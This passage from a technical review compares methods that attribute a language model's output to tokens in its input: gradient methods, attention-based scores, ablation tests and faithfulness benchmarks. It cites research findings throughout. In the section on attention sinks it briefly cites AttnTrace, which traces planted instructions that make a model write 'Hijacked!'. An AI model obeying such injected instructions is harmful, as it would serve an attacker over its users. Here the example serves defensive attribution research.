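That assumption is often wrong. Suppose document A raises the log-odds of "1931" from −4 to 10, and so its probability from 0.018 to 0.99995. Removing the document would lower the log-probability by about 4. But at log-odds of 10, the slope of the log-probability is only 0.00005, so a straight-line estimate of the fall is about 0.0006. The estimate is far too small because the probability is already so close to 1 that a small change to the input hardly affects it.

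Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline x′, often all zeros, to the real input x. For each number in the embedding,

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα.

In the example, a path from −4 to 10 crosses the steep part of the curve, so the method recovers the whole effect of 4. In general, the scores add up to the difference between f at the input and f at the baseline. The scores depend on the baseline the researcher picks, and the points along the path are blends of embeddings that don't correspond to any actual text. The method also needs a forward and a backward pass at each point, and 20 points is a typical setting.

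Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that Integrated Gradients can still miss an influence. Their example is a function that outputs x₁ + x₂ − 2 when this is positive and 0 otherwise. At the input (0, 0), both the output and the gradient are 0. The function is also flat along the path from the baseline (−1, −1) to this input, so Integrated Gradients gives zero as well. Yet raising x₁ to 2.1 changes the output to 0.1. One could reply that Integrated Gradients explains the difference in output between the baseline and the input, which is zero here.

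HETA gives each input token the score

M × (0.5 × S + 0.5 × K).

M is the token's share of the attention that reaches the predicted position, weighted by the size of the information passed along. S measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes. The method is named after the Hessian, the table of all these second derivatives. K is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token masked.

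The curvature term is meant to detect influence that flat gradients miss, but it wouldn't help in Pramanik and colleagues' own example, because a flat function has no curvature either. It also wouldn't help with "1931" at log-odds of 10, where the curvature is about as small as the slope. K would detect the influence in that case, because it comes from an actual ablation. Pramanik and colleagues' component tests are consistent with this. In one test, the full method placed real evidence among its top five tokens in 86% of cases, compared with 77% without the curvature term, 73% without the masking term and 70% without the attention term.

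Some of HETA's reported results are hard to accept as they stand. One benchmark score is the attribution mass on relevant tokens minus the mass on irrelevant ones, with the total scaled to 1, so it can't exceed 1. The paper reports 4.80 for the model GPT-J. It also gives a running time of 455 seconds for 1,000 texts of 512 tokens on one A100 graphics processor. Masking every token separately would require about half a million runs of a 6-billion-parameter model, which would take hours on that processor. Either the software masks far fewer tokens or the reported time leaves out part of the computation.

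Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, keep to a single backward pass but change the quantity whose gradient they take. They start from the model's final hidden state y, the list of numbers from which it calculates all the next-token probabilities. The score of an input token is

‖ vᵀJ ‖,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of y with respect to the token's embedding, and v is a direction in which y could move. The choice of v determines what the map explains:

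- Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the logit of one chosen word. (A logit is the raw score that a model gives a word before it converts the scores into probabilities.)
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself, which controls how confident the prediction is.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small movement changes the whole distribution of next words the most, as measured by KL divergence.

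Fisher Scope has to be indirect because the KL divergence between a prediction and itself is zero, its minimum, so its slope there is also zero. Liu and colleagues instead use the curvature at that point, which they can calculate from the predicted probabilities and the model's output weights without another pass through the network.

In one demonstration, Semantic Scope traced Llama 3.2's prediction of "liberal" to the word "Columbia" in the prompt, and its prediction of "conservative" to "the South". Fisher Scope suits cases with many reasonable continuations. When a model from the same family translated Dante, Fisher Scope traced "world" to "mondo", but spread the influence over several Italian words where the model had to rephrase.

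Liu and colleagues compared the Scopes with older gradient methods on six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and two tasks, predicting a passage's last word and translating from German. They replaced the tokens each method ranked highest with zeros and measured the fall in the correct word's log-probability. The best Scope beat the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, often narrowly. With the smallest Llama model on last-word prediction, Fisher and Temperature Scope scored 1.32, input times gradient 1.28 and a random choice of tokens 0.26. Integrated Gradients did clearly better than the Scopes in one combination, Gemma-3 4B on translation, where it scored 1.34 against 1.20 for Fisher Scope.

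The Scopes avoid the flat gradients caused by near-certainty, which flattens the log-probability but not the logits or the hidden state. Flat regions deeper in the network remain a problem, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the network as linear around the input.

How long a backward pass takes depends on the software. Liu and colleagues' backward pass took 0.027 seconds, less than the 0.069 seconds for the forward pass, because they skipped the gradients for the model's own parameters. In the AT2 paper's timings, a backward pass took about four times as long as a forward pass.

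### Attention

Attention weights take little extra computation to use because the model already calculates them. The simplest attention score for a passage averages the weights on its tokens across all heads and layers. In the ContextCite experiments, this score worked almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. A high weight doesn't show that the rest of the network used the information the head mixed in.

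Averaging also misses indirect routes. Suppose the question's last token takes 0.6 of its mix from "1931" in one layer, and in the next layer the position where the model is about to write the date takes 0.5 of its mix from the question's last token. Some information about "1931" has then reached the answer, even if the answer position puts no weight on "1931" directly. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, follows such routes by multiplying the weights along each one (here 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3) and adding up the routes. In matrix form,

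rollout = Ã_L × … × Ã₂ × Ã₁, where Ã = ½(A + I).

A is a layer's attention matrix, averaged over its heads. The identity matrix I accounts for the information each position carries forward from the previous layer. Rollout leaves out the feed-forward layers between the attention steps, which also transform the information, and it weights all heads equally.

AT2, short for Attribution with Attention, learns which heads to trust. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give passage s the score

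score(s) = Σ θₕ × aₕ(s),

where the sum runs over every head h in every layer. The term aₕ(s) is the attention that the head pays to the passage, averaged over the answer's tokens, and θₕ is a learned coefficient for that head. To learn the coefficients, the software takes 2,000 example texts and performs 32 random ablations on each. It then adjusts the coefficients until the total score of the passages left in place tracks the log-odds of the original answer as closely as possible. During training, the software hides tokens from the attention heads instead of deleting them, so the rest of the text doesn't shift position.

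Training takes about 64,000 runs but is done only once for each model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of one ordinary run. AT2 found influential passages about as well as a ContextCite-style fit with many ablations, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention again did poorly. On the question about the shortest field goal, averaged attention gave its highest score to an apparently arbitrary word, while AT2 highlighted words related to the answer. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

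AT2 is fast because it predicts the effect of an ablation without performing one. Its coefficients reflect averages over the training examples, so they may not hold for a particular answer. It also uses only the direct attention weights from the answer tokens to the documents. If information travels through the question's last token, as in the rollout example, AT2 will miss it unless the direct weights also rise.

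### Similarity and document labels

Phukan and colleagues' method runs the model once on the documents, the question and the finished answer, and records each token's hidden state, a list of numbers, at one layer. To trace a phrase in the answer, it averages the hidden states of the phrase's tokens and searches the documents for the stretch of text with the most similar average. It measures similarity with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two averages.

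The method works well for finding copied text. In Verifiability-Granular, where each question comes with an average of about 69 passages, it picked the right passage about 77% of the time. BM25, a standard keyword search, was right 68% of the time, GPT-4 62% and human experts 92%.

Much of this success may come from matching identical words. With the larger models, accuracy on QuoteSum's training examples was highest at layer 0, where a token's representation depends only on the token itself. Phukan and colleagues left that layer out of their main results because it favours exact matches. When the same words appeared in several passages, the early layers did worse than a random choice among those passages, and the middle and later layers did better.

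Similarity between hidden states does not measure influence, even though the states come from inside the model, because the score involves no comparison with what the model would have done without the passage. In the town hall example, document A was essential even though nothing in it resembles a date. The software will even find matches for QuoteSum's answers, although people wrote them and the passages therefore could not have influenced a model's choice of words.

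*Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* uses another signal that takes little compute to obtain, the logits of document labels. Its method, LoDIT, places a label such as "AA" or "BB" around each document, around each sentence or before every word. A high logit for "AA" counts as evidence that document AA contributed to the token the model is writing. LoDIT then combines the scores of the tokens in each statement to choose that statement's citations.

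An ordinary model's label logits are unreliable because models are biased towards some labels and some list positions, whatever the documents contain. LoDIT therefore fine-tunes the model to write answers and attribute them at the same time. In one example, the correct document's label ranked higher after fine-tuning when the model wrote the token "rib", but it was still outside the top 1,000 tokens.

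LoDIT's logits show which label the model associates with the current word. A model can learn to associate a document's label with a word the document supports, even if the document did not affect that word. The LoDIT paper presents the logits as evidence of causal influence and criticizes MIRAGE for starting from the effect of all the documents together, even though LoDIT never removes any documents and MIRAGE does so once. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so the scores explain the fine-tuned model, not the original.

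The table compares what these methods need to explain one answer. "Measures" means the software removes or masks text and observes the effect, and "infers" means it estimates influence from some other signal.

| Method | What it needs | Usual granularity | Measures or infers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Answer probabilities; one run per passage | Sentence or document | Measures |
| ARC-JSD | All next-token probabilities; one run per sentence | Sentence | Measures |
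| ContextCite | Answer probabilities; 32 or more runs | Sentence | Measures random removals, then infers each sentence's share |
| Exact Shapley value | Answer probabilities; 2ᴺ runs for N passages | Any, if N is small | Measures |
| TokenShapley | Embeddings of the text; no ablation runs | Token | Infers |
| Gradient norm, input times gradient | Model internals; one backward pass | Token | Infers |
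| Integrated Gradients | Model internals; about 20 forward and backward passes | Token | Infers |
| HETA | Model internals; second derivatives and masked runs | Token | Measures in one term, infers in the others |
| Jacobian Scopes | Model internals; one backward pass | Token | Infers |
| Averaged attention, rollout | Attention weights; no extra runs | Token | Infers |
| AT2 | Attention weights; about 64,000 runs once per model | Token or sentence | Infers, after training on measured removals |
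| Hidden-state similarity | Hidden states; one run | Phrase | Infers |
| Document-label logits (LoDIT) | A fine-tuned model; no extra runs | Document | Infers |

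## Do the colours fall on the tokens that mattered?

Many of these methods infer influence without removing any text, so researchers need to check the maps against what happens when the text changes. A map is faithful if its scores match each token's actual influence on the model's output. The correct scores for a real model and document aren't known, so researchers delete or replace the highlighted words and measure how the answer's probability changes, or they plant evidence in a text so that they know in advance which tokens should be highlighted.

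### Deleting the highlighted words

To draw a deletion curve, the software deletes tokens one after another, starting with the highest score, and records the answer's probability after each deletion. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall early. Suppose two maps of document A pick out the same three words for the answer token "1931", but rank them differently. With all the words present, the probability of "1931" is 0.92. The other probabilities, also invented, are:

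| Order of deletion | After one word | After two | After three | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1931", "opened", "Halden" | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| "Halden", "opened", "1931" | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

The average fall is much larger for the map that put "1931" first. For an insertion curve, the software instead starts with none of the words and adds them back in order of score, and the probability should rise early.

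Other tests make a single cut. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use two common ones:

comprehensiveness = f(all tokens) − f(all tokens except the top k)

sufficiency = f(all tokens) − f(only the top k tokens)

Here f is usually the log-probability of the answer. A faithful map should have a high comprehensiveness score, because deleting its top tokens lowers f a lot, and a low sufficiency score, because keeping only those tokens lowers f very little. With k = 3, the two maps in the table get the same comprehensiveness score because they have the same top three words. Shilpika and colleagues also use infidelity, which tests the size of the attribution scores as well as their order. The software changes the input at random many times, uses the attribution scores to predict each change in the output, and averages the squared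 errors.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, ran deletion and retention tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Their score is the average probability (in per cent) when the model keeps only the top tokens, minus the average probability when it loses them, and higher is better. They used the datasets Known 1000 (short factual sentences to complete), SQuAD (questions about a paragraph) and IMDb (film reviews to classify as positive or negative).

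| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Input times gradient | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Averaged attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Layer-wise Target Propagation is the paper's own method. The ranking of the other methods changes with the dataset. Rollout does worse than a random order on Known 1000 but far better than random on SQuAD. DePass, which splits the model's internal states into a contribution from each token, does well on SQuAD but much worse than random on IMDb, where the evidence for a verdict is spread over many words. Plain gradients do no better than chance on SQuAD.

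Two methods that ranked the tokens identically would have had identical results, so these gaps also show that the methods rank the tokens' importance differently, even for the same model and text.

### Damaged text, and unequal amounts of it

Jantsch and colleagues "delete" a token by replacing its embedding with zeros. They acknowledge that the model may never have been trained on such inputs, a common problem with ablation. Removing a token from the text can also break the sentence. If document A becomes "The Halden bridge in", the probability of "1931" may fall partly because the sentence is incomplete. Retention tests damage the text even more, since they may leave the model only two or three isolated words to answer from.

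Replacing "1931" with "1928" keeps the sentence natural, but then the result depends on the replacement. Shilpika and colleagues warn that test results are comparable only when every method faces the same kind of change. Their own attribution score avoids choosing one replacement by averaging over the whole vocabulary:

score = ln( P(answer | prompt) / Σ P(v in the slot) × P(answer | prompt with v) )

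The sum runs over every token v that could fill the slot, with each term weighted by the probability the model assigns to v given the rest of the prompt. A word that is easy to predict from its surroundings therefore scores close to zero, however much the answer depends on it. The calculation is also slow, and Shilpika and colleagues tried it on only seven prompts and on models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

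A different problem affects "soft" tests, which treat each word's score as the probability of keeping it in the text. A word with a score of 0.9 stays in nine runs out of ten, and a word with a score of 0.1 stays in one. Huang and Chan point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (January 2026) that a method with higher scores overall keeps more of the text, which can improve its result even if it ranks the words poorly.

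The effect is large. On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words, gradient methods about 20 and raw attention 17. Although random scores contain no information, they got 0.132 on the soft version of the sufficiency test (where higher is better), while the established methods all got between 0.032 and 0.089.

Huang and Chan's solution is to raise every score to a power α, choosing α separately for each map so that the average score equals a target π:

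(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π,

where m is the number of words and sᵢ the score of word i. Suppose one map gives four words the scores 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. The first keeps 1.2 words on average and the second keeps 3. With α at about 4.6, the second map's scores become roughly 0.62, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.19, so it too keeps 1.2 words. The order of the words never changes. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random samples at each.

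Much of the difference between methods disappears when the amount of text is controlled. Huang and Chan's own gradient method had the best average on comprehensiveness for both Llama and Mistral, but no method dominated on sufficiency. For one of the two models, random scores averaged 0.499 on comprehensiveness, and all the real methods were between 0.490 and 0.520. When methods beat random scores, it was mostly with more than half of the words kept. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the tasks need that much context or the methods rank their top words in the wrong order. Their test equalizes the amount of text but still damages the inputs, because it replaces embeddings with zeros.

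### A secret in a long text

Researchers who plant the evidence themselves know which tokens should be coloured without having to delete anything. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) hides a made-up fact in a long, irrelevant text. The prompt opens with general instructions, followed by an essay that mentions a weekend on an island off Maine. Somewhere in the middle, it states that the password to the zone of Hagazin is "Yin", and it ends by asking for the password.

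Zhang and colleagues first checked that the model answered "Yin". They then had each attribution method score every input token for its influence on that word, and calculated

hit ratio = (scores on the instructions, the secret and the question) / (all scores).

The table shows the percentage of attribution mass on the relevant parts of the prompt for LLaMA-2-7B, averaged over different positions of the secret. "Equal scores" is a map that colours every token the same.

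| Method | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.5 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Gradient norm | 11.5 | 8.2 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Input times gradient | 12.2 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| TDD | 15.6 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7 | 14.8 | 9.9 | 5.2 |
| AtMan | 19.9 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| AT2 | 21.2 | 18.3 | 12.3 | 6.6 |
| Attention bias optimization | 41.8 | 31.7 | 25.5 | 18.8 |

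TDD converts internal states into word predictions, TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values from random samples, and AtMan reduces the model's attention to one token at a time. Attention bias optimization is Zhang and colleagues' own method.

Zhang and colleagues report that every existing method put most of its attribution mass on the irrelevant essay, even with the shortest prompts. Beyond 2,000 tokens, several methods did about as well as giving every token the same score, and at 4,000 tokens, input times gradient did worse. With Mistral-7B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the best existing method misplaced about 95% of its mass at 10,000 tokens.

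In an example map from AT2, some of the misplaced colour fell on common function words such as "the", "is" and "of", on punctuation, and at the breaks between sentences. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing methods highlight tokens that are prominent in the structure of attention rather than tokens that affect the output. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient methods don't take attention weights as input and did worse than AT2.

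The paper refers to six existing methods in some places and seven in others. Its graph shows seven, and the tables leave out attention rollout. It also gives the shortest prompt as 100 tokens in one sentence, but the graph and the description of the experiment both start at 500. The correct figure must be 500, because the relevant parts come to about 75 tokens. In a prompt of 100 tokens, a map that coloured everything equally would have a hit ratio of 75%, so it would be strange if "over half misplaced" were true of every method.

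### Is the hit ratio a fair measure?

A map can rank the tokens perfectly and still have a low hit ratio. For example, a prompt might have 1,000 tokens, of which 75 are relevant. If each relevant token scores 3 and each of the other 925 scores 1, every relevant token outranks every irrelevant one, but the hit ratio is only 225 / (225 + 925), or about 20%, roughly what AT2 achieved. Adding 3,000 irrelevant tokens that also score 1 lowers the ratio to about 5%, because there are more small scores to add up.

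Something like this happened in the experiment, where AT2's hit ratio on Mistral-7B fell from 20.4% at 1,000 tokens to 5.6% at 10,000. Based on those figures, the average relevant token scored about 3.3 times as much as the average irrelevant token in the shorter prompt and about 8 times as much in the longer one. By that measure, AT2 got better at separating the two as the text grew. Prompt length doesn't explain the gradient methods' results on LLaMA-2 at 4,000 tokens, where their average scores for relevant and irrelevant tokens were almost the same.

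The hit ratio can also be too high, because it counts the opening instructions as relevant. A map with all its colour on "You are a helpful AI chat bot" would get 100%. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the essay has no influence on the answer, but they did not test this by removing parts of it. If a long essay makes the model less certain of the password, a faithful map should give the essay some score.

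Another experiment in the same paper depends only on how the methods rank tokens. Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and checked whether the model could still answer. With 90% of the tokens gone, Qwen3-14B answered 41% of the questions correctly when tokens were ranked by gradient norm, 56% with AT2 and 65% with attention bias optimization. When all tokens had equal scores, it answered 3.6% correctly. The comparison with the password test is indirect because the models and task differ, but it suggests that even methods with very low hit ratios can rank tokens usefully.

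How much a low hit ratio matters therefore depends on the display. Many faint scores elsewhere do little harm if a tool shades single tokens and the reader looks at the darkest ones, but they do a lot of harm if the tool adds up scores by paragraph. In the 1,000-token example, an irrelevant paragraph of 300 tokens would total 300, while a 20-token secret would total only 60.

### Attention bias optimization

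Zhang and colleagues got the idea for their method from a variation on the password test. They planted three contradictory passwords, "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin", and found that models favoured whichever came first. They then added a positive number, or bias, to the second message's attention logits, which are the raw values that the model converts into attention weights. As they increased the bias, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40% and overtook that of "Yin".

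Attention bias optimization searches for the biases that would make a given answer token more likely. Each input token i gets a bias αᵢ, which is the same in every attention head and layer, and the software adjusts the biases to minimize

−ln P(answer token | biases) + λ × Σ σ(αᵢ).

The first term shrinks as the answer token becomes more probable. The second is a penalty that grows with the biases, where σ maps each bias to a value between 0 and 1 and λ sets the penalty's strength. After 50 to 200 rounds of adjustment, each token's bias is its attribution score. Zhang and colleagues also tried separate biases for each head and layer, but this made the optimization unstable without improving the scores.

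The method roughly doubled the best existing hit ratio on 1,000-token prompts and nearly tripled it on 4,000-token prompts. It still put about 58% of its attribution mass on the essay in the shorter prompts and 81% in the longer ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results vary between runs.

Part of that instability may come from the formula. Attention weights depend only on the differences between logits, so lowering all the biases by the same amount reduces the penalty without changing anything in the model. The final scores may then depend on the biases' starting values and on when the software stopped.

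The scores show which tokens would make the answer more likely if the model attended to them more. Suppose documents A and C both state that the bridge opened in 1931, and the model took the date from document A. Attending more to document C might also make "1931" more likely, so document C could get a high score even though it had little influence on the original answer.

Zhang and colleagues' work on arithmetic problems is better evidence that attention matters than that the scores are faithful. They took 50 problems that a model had got wrong by misreading a word, and added a bias to that word. In one problem, the model had overlooked "remaining" in "25% of the remaining" students and answered 55% instead of 60%. The bias corrected 45 of the 50 answers. But the researchers had picked the words by hand, so the result is weak evidence that the method would have found them.

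### Is attention an explanation?

The debate over attention maps predates today's chatbots. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could lead to similar predictions. According to Shilpika and colleagues, Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply that year, *Attention is not not Explanation*, argued that the explanatory value of attention depends on what counts as an explanation and how researchers test it.

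If different weights would have led to the same prediction, the weights the model used are not the only possible explanation of it, but they may still have affected it. In the password experiment, changing attention changed the answer. In Jantsch and colleagues' tests, simple averages of the attention weights beat Integrated Gradients on all three datasets, although rollout, which uses weights from the same model, did much worse. It is now more useful to ask how to combine the weights so that they match the effects of changing the text.

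One obstacle is the attention sink, a token, typically near the start of the text, that attracts a disproportionate share of attention. *AttnTrace* (2025), which traces malicious instructions in prompts, suggests that models may use sink tokens to gather information about whole sentences, which may make the weights on other tokens noisy. If so, a full stop could be coloured because information passed through it, even though it has no bearing on the answer. In the password test, sinks in the opening instructions would even raise the hit ratio.

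Attention can also be split between several texts that lead to the same answer. *AttnTrace* gives the example of two planted instructions, either of which could alone make the model write "Hijacked!" With both in the prompt, each may get a lower attention weight than it would have had alone.

### Maps that mostly show position

Jin, Dong and Li, in *RIFT* (October 2026), tested attention-based scores against the effects of replacing words. Most of their prompts mix short records such as "river: M" with filler text and ask for the letter that belongs to one key. For each prompt, they picked 12 tokens and replaced each one with another of the same kind, such as a letter with an unused letter. They measured how much this changed the difference between the logit of the correct answer and the logit of a letter that never appeared as a value. They did this twice per token, with different replacements,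 and averaged the sizes of the two changes. This average, the replacement label, is their estimate of the token's true influence. They did something similar with Wikipedia questions from SQuAD.

They then compared each method's ranking of the 12 tokens with the ranking by replacement label, using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The table shows averages over the 576 prompts in the final tests, which used three Qwen3 models and one Llama model. "Nearness" ranks tokens by how close they are to the answer.

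| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Nearness | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one record | 283 | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Follow two linked records | 34 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| Recall the first of two values | 131 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Across the nine combinations of model and task set, RIFT's correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.68. The labels are noisy: those from two random replacements of the same token agreed at only 0.59 to 0.71. Jin and colleagues fixed their code and the rule for success before they calculated any of the labels in these tests, so they are unlikely to have picked a method to fit the results.

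RIFT treats the model as an electrical network. Each token has a node at every layer, and the links between nodes carry the averaged attention weights. A link between two tokens' positions has a resistance of 2 divided by its attention weight, so a weight of 0.4 gives a resistance of 5 and a weight of 0.02 gives 100. A link that stays at the same position has a resistance between 1 and 2. A token's score is 1 divided by the total resistance of its easiest route to the answer, so a single weak link rules out a route.

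The easiest route from the token that held the answer to the answer position was nearly always a single jump. RIFT is therefore close to looking up the strongest attention weight between the two positions, though that simpler score did somewhat worse.

Attention flow uses the same links but treats them as pipes, and calculates how much could flow from a token to the answer through all routes combined. In 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts, it ranked the tokens exactly by position, with the earliest highest, regardless of their content. If a tool used it on the bridge question with such a model, document A would get the higher score for both "steel" and "1931" simply because it comes first.

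The reason is that a token can pass information only to itself and to later tokens. With two layers, information from the token just before the answer position has two routes: it can move in the first layer or in the second. From two places back there are three, because it can also stop at the token in between. In general, a token d places back in a model with L layers has

(d + L − 1)! / ( d! × (L − 1)! )

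routes to the answer. With 28 layers, that is 28 routes from one place back and about 3 × 10²⁷ from 100 places back. If all links were equally strong, rollout would grow in proportion to the number of routes, and attention flow in proportion to d + 1. RIFT would give every token the same score, because it counts only the best route.

Real links vary in strength, but attention flow has a simpler limit. Flow that starts at a token must enter the answer position in the last layer, through that token or a later one. It therefore can't exceed the total weight of those last-layer links, and this total can only grow as the starting token moves earlier in the text. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, the flow equalled this limit exactly.

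The bias was weaker in Llama, where attention flow's correlation with nearness was between −0.67 and −0.55. Rollout was also strongly biased, with correlations between −0.91 and −0.54. The inventors of rollout and attention flow had expected both methods to favour early tokens in models of this type and suggested a correction, which Jin and colleagues didn't test.

A model can also have a real preference for early text, as in the experiment with three passwords, so more colour on the first document isn't always an error. To check, one can swap the documents and redraw the map. If the answer doesn't change and the colour stays on whichever document comes first, the map is probably showing position.

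Much of RIFT's success comes from finding the right record. On the lookup tasks, a baseline that simply marked every token in the relevant records would have reached 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT. Among the remaining tokens, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. But on the Wikipedia questions, RIFT scored about 0.07 higher than a baseline that marked the answer word and the words shared with the question.

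RIFT also doesn't use the answer token in its calculation, so it can't show why a model wrote "1931" rather than "1928". The labels record the size of a change but not its direction. When Jin and colleagues accounted for direction, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.47.

The experiments are small by current standards. The prompts had at most 307 tokens, the models had at most 4 billion parameters, and every answer was a single token. More than three quarters of the prompts were artificial, and the Wikipedia questions included only those that the model answered correctly. Retrieval systems often use much longer documents and write answers of several sentences, and Jin and colleagues have not yet tried RIFT on either.

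### What theory rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a limit that better engineering can't remove. It applies to methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. Features are the pieces of input that get scores, such as tokens. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference in output between the baseline and the actual input. It is linear if, whenever the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

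The theorem concerns questions about what happens near the actual input, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, scores that are both complete and linear can't guarantee better answers to such questions than random guessing.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the output is 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 0.5 at the actual input, x = 1. Completeness requires a score of 0.5. But one model's output might rise steadily between these points, while another's climbs to 1 at x = 0.5 and then falls back to 0.5. Raising x slightly above 1 would increase the first model's output and lower the second's, yet the score is the same for both. If the output at x = 1 were also 0, the score would be 0 even if the output were changing steeply there.

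The guarantee fails in the worst case, but real models may not be that bad. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this with experiments on eight sets of images and tables, where the methods also often failed. Their formal proof assumes inputs that vary continuously, though they say it extends to sufficiently rich discrete ones. Despite this proof, the scores still measure the effect of moving from the baseline to the input, but they can mislead someone who reads them as the answer to another question. With an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients compares "1931" with a row of zeros, but a reader may want to know what would have happened if the document had contained "1928" instead.

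Other impossibility results rest on different assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions when some features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. Group scores may suit cases like the two documents that together date the bridge, where neither has an effect without the other.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once reflect each model, stay the same after retraining, and rank every feature. Their theorem is about the overall importance of features across retrained models. A token map explains one answer from one model, so here the theorem is mainly a reason not to expect the same ranking from a retrained version.

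Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out, then running the model repeatedly on inputs that test it. The false-date test that Abbas and colleagues used does this for a date in a source document.

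## What does a highlighted or blank token prove about the use of evidence?

The false-date test can reveal things that a map can't, even if every score on the map is accurate. Most scores estimate the effect of removing text, but readers usually have other questions, such as whether the documents support the word, or whether the model took it from them rather than from memory.

### Four combinations of influence and support

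The table gives an example of each combination, with invented probabilities. We can assume that the model learned about the Golden Gate Bridge in training but has never come across the Halden bridge.

| Combination | Document | Answer word | With documents | Without | Log ratio | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence and support | "The Halden bridge opened in 1931." | "opened in **1931**" | 0.92 | 0.02 | 3.83 | Dark |
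| Influence only | "Work on the Halden bridge began in 1931." | "opened in **1931**" | 0.85 | 0.02 | 3.75 | Dark |
| Support only | "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937." | "opened in **1937**" | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 | Blank |
| Neither | "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937." | "its chief engineer was **Strauss**" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | Blank |

The colours show which words depend on the documents, but not whether the documents support the statements. A misread document produces almost the same dark shade as a correctly read one, so the reader has to check the highlighted sentence to notice that it gives the date construction started.

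A blank word is just as ambiguous. The date 1937 and the name Joseph Strauss are both blank, but the document confirms the date and doesn't mention Strauss. Strauss was in fact the chief engineer, but if the model had been equally confident in a wrong name, that name would be blank too.

A statement can be influenced by a source and supported by it, and still be false. In one test, Abbas and colleagues changed the release year of the first iPhone to 1967 in the retrieved passages, and Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. The passages caused this answer and support it, but the correct year is 2007.

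Text that a passage influences but does not support is not always a mistake either. When Abbas and colleagues edited passages to date the last season of the television series *Jersey Shore* to 2029, Qwen2.5-14B repeated the date but added that it might be an error. No passage contains that warning, but the strange date prompted it. The model gave warnings like this in about a quarter of the test cases, while the 7-billion-parameter version did so only once.

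### When the model already knew the answer

The blank "1937" shows only that removing the document barely changes the token's probability, not that the model ignored the document. Suppose we change the document to say that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1933, and the probability of "1937" falls from 0.97 to 0.10. The log ratio for this change is about 2.3, compared with 0.01 for removing the document. The date in the document therefore affects the prediction. Removing the document had little effect because its original date matched what the model predicts without it.

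This seems to be common. Abbas and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B their questions without any passages, and it produced the relevant value from memory for 220 of 425 claims. When they then gave it passages with a false value, it gave the false value in 191 of those 220 cases (87%) and the original in the other 29. It gave the original in only 6 of the 205 cases where it hadn't produced the value from memory.

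*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) contains similar evidence from tests of a model on questions that it answers correctly by itself. On three sets of these questions, the model's accuracy was 86% to 94% with correct passages but 20% to 32% with wrong ones.

Prior knowledge confounds any map based on removing documents. If the model can give the same answer without a document, that document's score falls, even though the model may well have been following it. Changing what the document says, rather than removing it, tests whether the model would have followed it.

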